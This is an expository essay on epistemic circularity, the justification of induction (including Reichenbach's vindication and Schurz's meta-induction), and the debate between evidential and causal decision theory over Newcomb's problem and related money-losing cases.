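In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable. Roxanne has no reason to think that it is, or that it isn't, but believes whatever it reads. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, has Roxanne read it once a day for ten days and reason as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full" today.
2. The tank is full today.
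3. So the gauge is right today.
4. The gauge has been right on all ten days, by the same reasoning each day.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Something has gone wrong, since Roxanne has looked only at the gauge, but a reliabilist will find it hard to say where. Roxanne sees the dial clearly, so the belief about the reading is justified. The gauge is in fact reliable, so the belief about the tank is justified too. The remaining steps are simple logic and an ordinary generalisation from ten cases.

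Barnett explains what each way of blocking the argument commits an objector to. Suppose the objector grants that Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but denies that she is justified in believing that the gauge is right. The objector then has to say that people can be unjustified in believing an obvious consequence of their justified beliefs. Someone who objects only to the last step, the generalisation, has to say that ten correct readings are no reason to expect an eleventh. Rejecting the generalisation may not be enough, either. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. One look at the dial would then "prove" that it is always right, without any generalising.

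Barnett would stop Roxanne earlier, at the belief that the tank is full. On this view, nobody may trust a source without already having some justification for thinking it reliable. That is plausible for a fuel gauge but harder to maintain for every source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that we can never begin if we need to know that a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, and need to learn some truths before we can know which sources are reliable. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, hope to avoid both problems by placing modest restrictions on Roxanne's kind of reasoning, which they think are enough to save reliabilism from the objection.

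Titelbaum argues that Roxanne's test is flawed because it could not have come out against her gauge. He writes, "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing lies if he hasn't. The jester tells stories all evening, and they happen to be true, but the king learns nothing from them. A broken gauge would also have scored ten out of ten on Roxanne's test, so the likelihood ratio between a good gauge and a broken one is 1.

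### Checking the senses with the senses

Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but Alston asks what we could use to check the senses. Suppose somebody collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. If one of those beliefs was that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the investigator has to go and look to find out whether it was true. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph.

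Anybody who accepts the premises of a track-record argument for the reliability of the senses is already relying on the senses in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity because "the senses are reliable" is not one of the premises. He thinks that memory, introspection and reasoning probably have the same problem.

Alston holds that a circular track-record argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies believing that there is a tree, as long as the viewer has no reason to doubt it. The viewer can then form many justified beliefs about trees and goldfinches before having any justified belief about eyesight, and can use them as evidence that eyesight is reliable. In this way, someone who trusts their eyes without thinking about it could come to believe explicitly that their eyes are reliable. But the argument can't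 convince someone who really doubts the senses, because that person would also doubt the premises.

Alston later admitted that this argument achieves little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1993 remark that a crystal-ball gazer can likewise say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record, as checked by crystal ball, shows that they are. The argument works only if the source is reliable, but it looks the same to the person using it either way, so it can't help them find out whether their source is reliable.

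### Induction and counter-induction

Inductive reasoning means expecting things that have happened regularly to keep happening. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents this as a dilemma. Nobody can prove by logic alone that the future will resemble the past, because it might not. And anyone who argues that induction will work because it has worked so far is already using induction, so the argument is circular.

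In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black defended the appeal to induction's past success. The appeal uses induction to get from its premise to its conclusion, but, like Alston's argument about the senses, it does not have its conclusion as a premise. But people can defend a terrible rule in the same way, such as counter-induction, which means expecting whatever has happened less often.

| | Induction | Counter-induction |
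|---|---|---|
| Rule | Expect what has usually happened | Expect what has seldom happened |
| The rule's record | It has usually succeeded | It has seldom succeeded |
| The rule applied to its own record | It will succeed next time | It will succeed next time |

A counter-inductivist who has lost every bet so far can treat the losses as a reason for confidence. Pointing to induction's better record doesn't answer them, because a good record is a reason to trust a rule only for someone who already reasons inductively. Black's defence of induction might satisfy people who use induction and want to know whether their beliefs fit together, but it can't settle an argument between an inductivist and a counter-inductivist.

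### Validation and vindication

Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1950 that "justify" has two meanings. To validate a claim is to derive it from principles that are already in force. A referee validates a penalty by citing the rules of football. To vindicate a principle is to show that adopting it serves some aim, as when the league defends a rule against dangerous tackles by showing that it prevents injuries. People cannot validate the most basic principles, because there is nothing more basic to derive them from. Feigl thought that people could still vindicate those principles, although a vindication appeals only to people who share the aim.

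Hans Reichenbach had already tried to defend induction in this way. Suppose a machine releases balls one after another, and we want to find the long-run share of red ones. Reichenbach's inductive rule is to estimate this as the share observed so far, and to update the estimate with each new ball. If the share settles towards some value p, then by the definition of a limit the observed share will eventually come within any chosen distance of p and stay there. If it never settles, there is no long-run share for any method to find, so induction will succeed if any method can.

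Reichenbach's argument doesn't assume that nature is regular, so Hume's charge of circularity doesn't apply to it. But it doesn't show that induction will succeed, or that it has succeeded at any particular time. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* raises the objection that even if induction eventually succeeds, it may do so too late to be useful.

The argument also supports too many rules. Suppose that after n balls a rival takes the observed share of red and adds 5/n. If 3 of the first 10 balls are red, induction estimates 30% and the rival's rule estimates 80%. After 1,000 balls the two estimates are half a percentage point apart, and they approach the same limit, so Reichenbach's argument vindicates both rules equally. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon (1991) shared Reichenbach's sense that the problem was real but acknowledged that his solution had not persuaded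 most other philosophers.

### Betting on the best method so far

An inductivist can also learn from other people's methods. If Norman kept being right about the President, someone who recorded his successes would soon start asking him. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, has built a justification of induction on this idea. He calls applying induction to the track records of competing methods "meta-induction". In the talk described in UC Irvine's *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), Schurz concedes that nobody can show without circularity that induction is reliable, but argues that meta-induction is optimal, meaning that in the long run it does at least about as well as the best available method.

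The strategy of copying whichever method has done best so far doesn't have this property. Suppose there are two methods, and on every round the one that is ahead is wrong and the other is right. When they are tied, the one the copier picks is wrong. The copier is then never right, even though each method is right half the time.

Schurz avoids this by averaging. The meta-inductivist gives each method a weight equal to the amount by which its score has exceeded the meta-inductivist's own score so far, and gives no weight to methods that have done no better. The next prediction is the weighted average of the methods' predictions. Mathematicians who study machine learning have proved a guarantee for this strategy. If there are m methods and the score for each prediction lies between 0 and 1, then after n rounds:

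best method's average score − meta-inductivist's average score ≤ √(m/n)

With 10 methods, the gap is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000. The guarantee requires predictions that can be averaged, such as probabilities, and a scoring rule that doesn't penalise averaging. It assumes nothing about the world, so it holds even if a demon chooses what happens.

The theorem compares the meta-inductivist only with the methods on the list. If all of them are useless, the meta-inductivist will be useless too. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that new methods keep appearing, and that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that holds for a growing list. This matters partly because m/n in the formula would never shrink if the number of methods grew as fast as the number of rounds.

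Schurz needs a second step to get from meta-induction to everyday induction. Inductive methods have had the best record so far, so the meta-inductivist should now favour them. Schurz thinks this appeal to past success is no longer circular, because the theorem has already justified choosing between methods by their past success. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, finds no convincing argument that this justification carries over to everyday induction. The theorem seems to give, at most, a reason to follow inductive methods in the next prediction, while they still have the best record. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to extend the approach to general claims.

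Even so, Schurz has an answer to the counter-inductivist that Black did not. Schurz can include counter-induction as one of the m methods, and the theorem holds whether or not it predicts best. Anyone who wants to predict well and accepts the way of scoring predictions has a reason to use meta-induction.

### When a track record supports a method

Assessing an ordinary track record doesn't require solving Hume's problem of induction. Roxanne assumes the world is fairly regular and only wants to know whether to trust the gauge. Measuring the fuel with a dipstick would help because the dipstick doesn't depend on the gauge. Titelbaum notes that philosophers often call for independent checks like this one but say little about what "independent" means. At a minimum, it must be possible to check whether the method succeeded without using the method itself. If Roxanne had marked the dipstick's scale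 by copying readings from the gauge, the two would agree however much fuel was in the tank.

An independent check can still be a bad test. If Roxanne checked her gauge with a good dipstick, but only just after filling the tank, a gauge stuck on "full" would pass every time. Titelbaum's rule against investigations that can't count against a claim excludes this test, and so does Deborah Mayo's requirement that a severe test would probably expose the claim if it were false. Roxanne should check the gauge when the tank is nearly empty.

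A record that is good evidence may still fail to persuade people who use a different method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having a good argument from convincing an audience, which also requires premises the audience accepts. An astrologer who counts satisfied clients and an astronomer who counts correct predictions could each claim the better record. Neither record could settle their dispute until they agreed on what counts as success. Their disagreement doesn't make the two measures equally good, though, and a rival can reject a sensible measure.

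Goldman says people normally assume a method will go on being right about as often as it has been, both in the long run and in other realistic situations. Alston similarly limits his definition of reliability to the kinds of situation in which people normally use a source. A gauge that passes every test on level ground may be wrong on a steep hill. Roxanne can test it on hills too, but no record can include the next trip, so she always has to judge which differences between that trip and past ones matter.

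Comparing two track records can also mislead, because the methods may have faced different tasks. Suppose two surgeons each operate on 1,000 patients. Surgeon A takes 900 low-risk patients, of whom 98% survive, and 100 high-risk patients, of whom 80% survive. Surgeon B takes 100 low-risk patients, of whom 99% survive, and 900 high-risk patients, of whom 85% survive. A's overall survival rate is 96.2% and B's is 86.4%, although B does better with both kinds of patient. Comparing patients with similar risks is fair here, but decision theorists still disagree about what a fair comparison would be in Newcomb's problem, where people who reason in one way reliably end up richer.

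## Newcomb's problem and the argument from riches

A game-show contestant faces two boxes. A clear box holds $10,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The contestant can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before filming, a computer program analyzed the contestant's brain scans and social media accounts and predicted the choice. The producers put the million in the opaque box if the program predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing, so nothing the contestant does now can change what is in it. The program is right about 90% of the time, both for one-boxers and for two-boxers.

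These figures come from *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019), a dialogue between a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe. Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophy in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

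Most one-boxers get a million dollars and most two-boxers get $10,000. Yet whether or not the million is in the box, taking both boxes pays $10,000 more. The two surgeons' records had the same pattern, and Surgeon A had the better overall record only because A had easier patients. Two-boxers think one-boxers likewise end up richer only because their boxes had more money in them.

### Two ways to calculate

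Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers, evidentialists, ask how likely each state of the box is given that they make a certain choice:

value of an act = sum over the possible states of P(state | act) × payoff of the act in that state

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,010,000 + 0.9 × $10,000 = $110,000

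An evidentialist therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, as an evidentialist calculates it, whenever the program is right more than 50.5% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The contents of the box are already settled, so a causalist uses the same probability of finding the million for both acts. Call it p:

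- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $10,000

A causalist takes both boxes whatever p is. Yet a causalist who is about to do so would be delighted to learn that they were going to take only one, because that would mean the million was probably there. As the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts it, causalists have to accept that rational people sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one.

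### The argument from riches

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, turned the taunt into an argument, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in four steps. In paraphrase:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
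3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to an option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Two-boxers can accept step 1, which is a claim about averages, even though about one in ten of them wins $1,010,000, more than any one-boxer gets. They can also accept step 2, since contestants know the rules and can do the arithmetic.

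Step 3 is ambiguous. It could mean that people who take one box end up richer than people who take both, or that a particular contestant would end up richer by taking one box than by taking both. Only the first claim follows from the first two steps. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares inferring the second claim from the first to booking a first-class ticket to get rich, because people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy. Step 4 depends on the second claim, because it is about the options open to someone standing in front of the boxes. Whatever is in the boxes, that person gets $10,000 less by taking only one.

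Evidentialists don't book first-class tickets to get rich either, because travellers already know roughly how much money they have, and buying a ticket tells them nothing new about it. The contestant in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, doesn't know what is in the opaque box, and the choice is good evidence about it. An evidentialist could repair the argument by adding the premise that one should choose the act with the highest average return, given what one knows. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this premise begs the question because it simply states EDT, which tells agents to maximise that average.

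Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, perhaps because they choose more rationally. To show why this fails, Wells changes the rule so that the million goes to people with blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month, while green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets rich because of eye colour, despite leaving the money in the clear box every time. Wells thinks ordinary one-boxers get rich in a similar way, because the predictor finds some trait in their brains and rewards them for it.

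The comparison is less damaging to evidentialists than it looks. Blue knows the colour of Blue's own eyes, so an evidentialist in Blue's place would take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the contestant doesn't know whether they have the trait, and their choice is evidence that they do. A causalist will say that this makes no difference because the choice doesn't give anyone the trait, but whether that matters is what the two sides disagree about.

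### Riches for the irrational

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), defended two-boxers by pointing out that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take when they chose. "The riches were reserved for the irrational," Lewis wrote. He borrowed the moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Schwarz imagines a dinner where the host offers a five-star menu to philosophers who have endorsed CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to those who have endorsed EDT. The first group eats better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT.

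Gallow notes that Gibbard and Harper also described a case in which the contestant can see the contents. One version uses two clear cups. The right cup always holds $10. The left cup holds $100 if the program predicted that the contestant would take only the left cup, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Evidentialists and causalists agree that people should take both cups, whatever they see, so an accurate program leaves their left cup empty and they get $10 each. Fred takes only the left cup, which holds $100, and leaves the $10 behind. Erica and Chloe agree that Fred made a mistake, although he won ten times as much as they did.

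Evidentialists therefore can't claim that the richer person always chose better. Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices, because Fred could see $100 and she could see an empty cup. In the box game, she and Chloe had the same options, information and desires, so Erica thinks their results are comparable.

A hostile predictor can make rational people poor if CDT is the right account of rationality, but Lewis found that it could not if EDT were right. Suppose a predictor announces that the million will go to people who make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is two-boxing, a contestant who believes the announcement expects $1,010,000 from taking both boxes and nothing from taking one. EDT then counts two-boxing as rational, which contradicts the assumption. If the choice is one-boxing, the contestant expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $10,000 from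 taking both, so EDT counts one-boxing as rational, which is again a contradiction. The two choices can't be tied either, because then neither would be irrational, the million would never be there, and taking both boxes would be worth $10,000 more.

A two-boxer knows while choosing that the predictor has set aside the riches for people who choose irrationally. An evidentialist can't be in that position. Evidentialists can be made poor in this way only if it surprises them, and two-boxers aren't surprised. Lewis concluded that neither side could use the riches to refute the other, and called it a "standoff".

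### Which long run?

To see where each side begs the question, suppose Erica and Chloe play the game many times, each repeating her original choice, and their choices never influence later predictions. Erica finds the million 90% of the time and Chloe 10%. The table shows the average return from each choice in each player's series of games.

| | Erica's long run (million there 90% of the time) | Chloe's long run (million there 10% of the time) |
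|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $910,000 | $110,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree on all four amounts but compare different ones. Erica compares the $900,000 she can expect to receive with the $110,000 Chloe can expect. Chloe holds the long run fixed and compares the two choices within it. Taking both boxes yields $910,000 rather than $900,000 in Erica's long run, and $110,000 rather than $100,000 in Chloe's.

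Even if Erica and Chloe agreed that a fair comparison requires people's circumstances to be alike, except for whatever their own choices make a difference to, they would still disagree about what a choice makes a difference to. Erica lets the contents of the box vary with the choice, as EDT does when it uses P(state | act), while Chloe keeps the contents the same, as CDT does. So neither has a measure of success that a neutral judge could apply before deciding which theory is right.

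Erica tries to break the tie by saying that she creates her own opportunities by deciding to take one box. Chloe replies that if choices never influence later predictions, the program could make all its predictions before the first round. Which long run Erica is in is therefore already settled by the time she makes her first choice. Erica concedes this, but still thinks she should want evidence of being in the better one. Her reply states EDT clearly but is not an independent reason to accept it.

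Schwarz, a two-boxer, would compare only people who face the same facts outside their control, and admits that he can't justify this without begging the question. He thinks Arif Ahmed, who would compare people with the same information, can't justify that either. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* tries to rule out the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get rich, using Harry Frankfurt's examples of an agent who chooses to do what somebody would otherwise have forced them to do. The argument applies only to people who accept the usual view that agents in these examples lack other opportunities.

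Chloe considers whether a causalist could give up the idea that rational people do well, and finds this too drastic. She first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have paid more in the same long run. But this rule makes both choices irrational in a game with two doors, where $100 is behind whichever door the program predicted she wouldn't open. The program is right 80% of the time, so whichever door she opens pays $20 on average, and the other would have paid $80.

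Chloe's final proposal is to measure how much each choice earns or wastes, compared with the alternative, over a long run of making that choice. Each door wastes $60, so she may open either. Two-boxing earns $10,000, and one-boxing wastes $10,000. Chloe calls this measure "wealth creation" and thinks it is a better sign of rationality than wealth.

In another game, her measure strangely favors the choice that earns less. Envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the program, which is right 90% of the time, predicted that the contestant would take Y. People who take X get $10 on average and waste $10, since Y would have paid $20. People who take Y get $20 but waste $70, since X would have paid them $90 on average. Chloe, who takes X, therefore wastes less than Erica, who takes Y, but ends up with half as much money on average. A causalist may accept this result, but it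 won't persuade anyone who doubts that people waste money they could never expect to collect.

Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents the problem as a play in which Professor Causey, an expert in avoiding shocks, keeps touching electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts that they will touch it, it shocks them if they do and shocks them slightly harder if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it plays a pleasant melody if they do and does nothing if they don't. Touching the outlet is better whichever prediction it made, but Causey gets hurt while cats, children and first-year students stay safe.

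In another laboratory, Professor Evidentia is about to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good. A week earlier, a device gave the visitor 20 shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would not shock her today. The visitor remembers whether she received them and begs Evidentia not to shock her. When the visitor tries to tell her, Evidentia refuses to listen, because knowing would make the shock pointless.

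Elga argues that nobody can consistently call both professors irrational, tempting as that is, because their situations have the same structure. He thinks irrelevant details are misleading us about at least one of them, and that each side should explain why the intuitions against it are mistaken.

### Evidentialists who lose money

Causalists have looked for games in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) imagines Mary, an evidentialist who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it.

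If Mary hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet looks better, because it pays $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, it still looks better, because it costs $1 instead of $2. So she always backs the Red Sox:

- Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 per game
- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70 per game

A causalist backs the Yankees every time, because no bet can affect who wins. Arntzenius has to assume that this causalist has no opinion about which bet they will place, since a bettor who was sure of backing the Yankees and then heard that the bet would lose could work out that the Red Sox would win.

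Ahmed and Price raise two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent, and it draws on Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone can coherently believe that an act affects the past. The predictor's announcement is odd, because if "you will win" would be true whichever team Mary backed, her bet would decide the game.

Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Mary knows what the predictor has just told her, so an evidentialist would compare bets that follow the same announcement. Among winning bets, those on the Red Sox pay $1 more, and among losing bets, they lose $1 less. Schwarz replies that sorting bets by what the bettor knows and then comparing their average returns is just EDT. Each side is also using the argument that the other uses in Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists compare overall averages and causalists compare like with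 like.

Wells designed a game to avoid complaints about unequal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The contestant has to accept the box, but can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. People should take it for free, which gains $1,000 on average.

Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor predicts whether the contestant will pay for the box. If the box holds the cheque and the prediction is "free", the predictor turns the light on. If the box holds the bill and the prediction is "pay", the predictor turns it off. Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to decide. The contestant can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

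Suppose the predictor is always right and an evidentialist sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would mean that the predictor expected this, and the light can be on in that case only if the box holds the cheque. Taking it for free would leave a one in three chance of the bill. The evidentialist's estimates are:

| | Pay $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ +$2,667 |
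| Light off | ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidentialist who looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off, and so lose $2,000 on average. Because evidentialists can foresee this loss, they pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000.

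Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so the evidentialist can't blame the predictor. The evidentialist could blame an inability to commit in advance to taking the box for free, but Wells answers that causalists can't commit in advance either and still do better. In a 2020 reply, Ahmed objected that the two players don't start in the same position, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson points out that this objection would also undermine the original argument from riches, since one-boxers expect to find the opaque box full and two-boxers expect to find it empty.

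Weatherson offers another game that doesn't depend on such a difference. A chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A guesser, who is very good at predicting the chooser's plan, then guesses how the coin landed. If the chooser's word gives no information about the coin, or comes as a surprise, the guesser guesses at random. The chooser's points are:

| Coin and word | Guess is right | Guess is wrong |
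|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "down" | 44 | 0 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist expects 44 points from saying "down", because the guesser will have predicted it and will guess correctly. The evidentialist expects only 34 from saying "up", the average of 28 and 40. So what the evidentialist says always reveals how the coin landed, and the evidentialist scores 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

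Someone who uses Chloe's measure says "up" after tails too, because "up" adds 12 relative to the alternative (34 − 22) and "down" adds only 4 (44 − 40). The guesser then learns nothing and guesses at random. This player averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127 points, about three times as many as the evidentialist.

But if the prize of 400 falls to 50, the same player averages only 39.5, less than the evidentialist. That prize is available only after heads, when both players say "up", so it is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches, but he doesn't think his game refutes EDT either. The game also doesn't favour every form of CDT, since some causalists would also say "down" after tails.

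Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that evidentialists' riches in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't carry over to other problems. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it.

### Paying for a losing bet

A two-boxer still gets at least $10,000, so ending up poorer than a one-boxer is a mild failure. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causalist chooses to lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The seller and the buyer both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

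Whichever box the buyer picks, it contains the $3 only if the seller was wrong:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Refusing to buy costs nothing, so an evidentialist refuses. The causalist reasons from probabilities that don't depend on the choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the seller predicted the buyer would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the chance that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. The two chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. The expected profit on that box is therefore at least:

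0.5 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50

The causalist buys the box for a dollar and, immediately after paying, agrees that it is probably empty. Over 1,000 such purchases, the causalist expects to gain at least $500 but loses about $250.

This case is harder for causalists to dismiss than the argument from riches. A two-boxer can say that the million was never available. But refusing to buy pays $0 whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer could always have broken even. Causalists can still reply that refusing isn't the best option either. If someone keeps buying box 1, buying box 2 instead would have made an average profit of at least $1.25 in the long run, and someone who keeps refusing usually passes up two full boxes. Even so, the fact that another choice would have made money is not an adequate defence of a method that leads buyers to lose money repeatedly.

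The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a causalist well enough to run the scheme. If she is right 55% of the time about which box the buyer will take, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The causalist then expects to make at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code could predict it perfectly.

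The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't predict the toss, the buyer makes an average profit of at least 50 cents. However, standard CDT never requires a coin toss, and permits one only when the two boxes look equally good. The seller can also discourage this by emptying the boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. A causalist then has a causal reason not to toss the coin, and again buys a box that is probably empty.

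Other causalists would change the theory. Some accept a choice only if it would still look best to someone who knew they were going to make it. Without a coin, none of the three options passes this test, because someone who knew they would buy one box would prefer the other, and someone who knew they would refuse would prefer to buy. A more promising change is to stop requiring exact probabilities. The buyer could consider a range of estimates, including one that box 1 is probably empty and one that box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. This buyer refuses both boxes, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so pays $10,000 more on every estimate. So the case may be stronger evidence against combining CDT with exact probabilities than against two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for this, although they call the case "devastating" for the standard theory.

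They also turn the average loss into a certain one. Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causalist knows on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday, and they expect to lose 25 cents on average by doing so. So they pay the 20 cents, even though they could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

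Causalists can point out that evidentialists also sometimes pay to restrict their own later choices. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an evidentialist would pay beforehand to commit to taking one box, but without that commitment would take both after seeing inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that seeing the contents gives the evidentialist new information, which explains the change of mind. The causalist gets no comparable information between Monday and Tuesday, and only switches from treating Tuesday's choice as something to predict to treating it as something to decide.

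A causalist could avoid the certain loss by choosing a plan for both days on Monday and sticking to it on Tuesday. Whatever the seller predicted, refusing both offers beats paying the 20 cents, so the causalist would never plan to pay. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so a plan to buy one of the boxes still looks profitable on Monday, and a causalist who follows it still loses money on average. A causalist who plans ahead is also judging whole plans instead of single acts. Some philosophers go further and judge a decision theory by how well its followers do.

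## Choosing a decision theory by how well its followers do

David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if people who have it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. In 2010 Christopher Meacham claimed more cautiously that we have some reason to prefer one decision theory to a rival if we expect its followers to be richer in general than the rival's. Greene calls theories built on this idea "success-first" and defends them by treating the choice of a decision theory as an experiment.

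On this view, a decision theorist should work like a drug researcher, who gives people a medicine and counts how many recover. The theorist uses thought experiments instead of trials, but still looks at the results before settling on principles. Greene takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people in separate rooms to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize if they matched. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, so players who follow it choose at random and match half the time. Most real people say "heads" and match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

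### What is the experiment testing?

An experimenter changes one thing, the independent variable, and observes the result. Greene argues that in Newcomb's problem the experimenter could change either of two things. Greene uses a version of the problem by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a rich psychologist who predicts people very accurately offers you a $1,000 bill. The Friday before, the psychologist put $1,000,000 in your bank account if they predicted you would refuse the bill, and nothing otherwise.

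An experimenter testing acts holds Friday's deposit fixed, because nothing people do on Monday can change it, and finds that accepting the bill always leaves them $1,000 richer. To test decision theories instead, the experimenter gives each person a theory before Friday and measures how much money they end up with. People whose theory tells them to refuse the bill usually get the million, because the psychologist foresees the refusal. Both experiments measure ordinary cause and effect, so a person can favour one-boxing without accepting EDT. Greene thinks the real disagreement about Newcomb's problem is over which experiment to run.

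Greene's reason for testing theories is that it would be odd if being rational made some people do worse than others with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. This argument does more to explain the disagreement than to settle it. On Monday you can still choose whether to take the bill, but it's too late to change which theory you followed on Friday, so a causalist can take the $1,000 while wishing they had been the kind of person who refuses it.

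### When both boxes are transparent

Evidentialists do well in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, but not when they can see the money. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the second contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the contestant to leave the $10,000 in the first. As with Gibbard and Harper's clear cups, evidentialists and causalists both take everything they see. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the results are:

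| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes both boxes (CDT and EDT) | $10,000 | $1,010,000 | $110,000 |
| Always takes only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |

A follower of a third theory could now ask evidentialists why they aren't rich. But one time in ten, a person who always takes only the second box sees that it is empty, leaves $10,000 behind and gets nothing. Greene notes that Frank Arntzenius calls people who favour one-boxing in this case "insane".

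Writing down a rule that produces the better average is also hard. Gauthier's rule was to carry out whatever plan would have been best to adopt at some earlier time, but he didn't specify the time. If that time falls after the prediction, the best plan is to take both boxes. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans they actually made, which doesn't help someone who learns of the prediction only when the boxes appear. Meacham's rule is to follow the strategy you would have committed to before you had any evidence.

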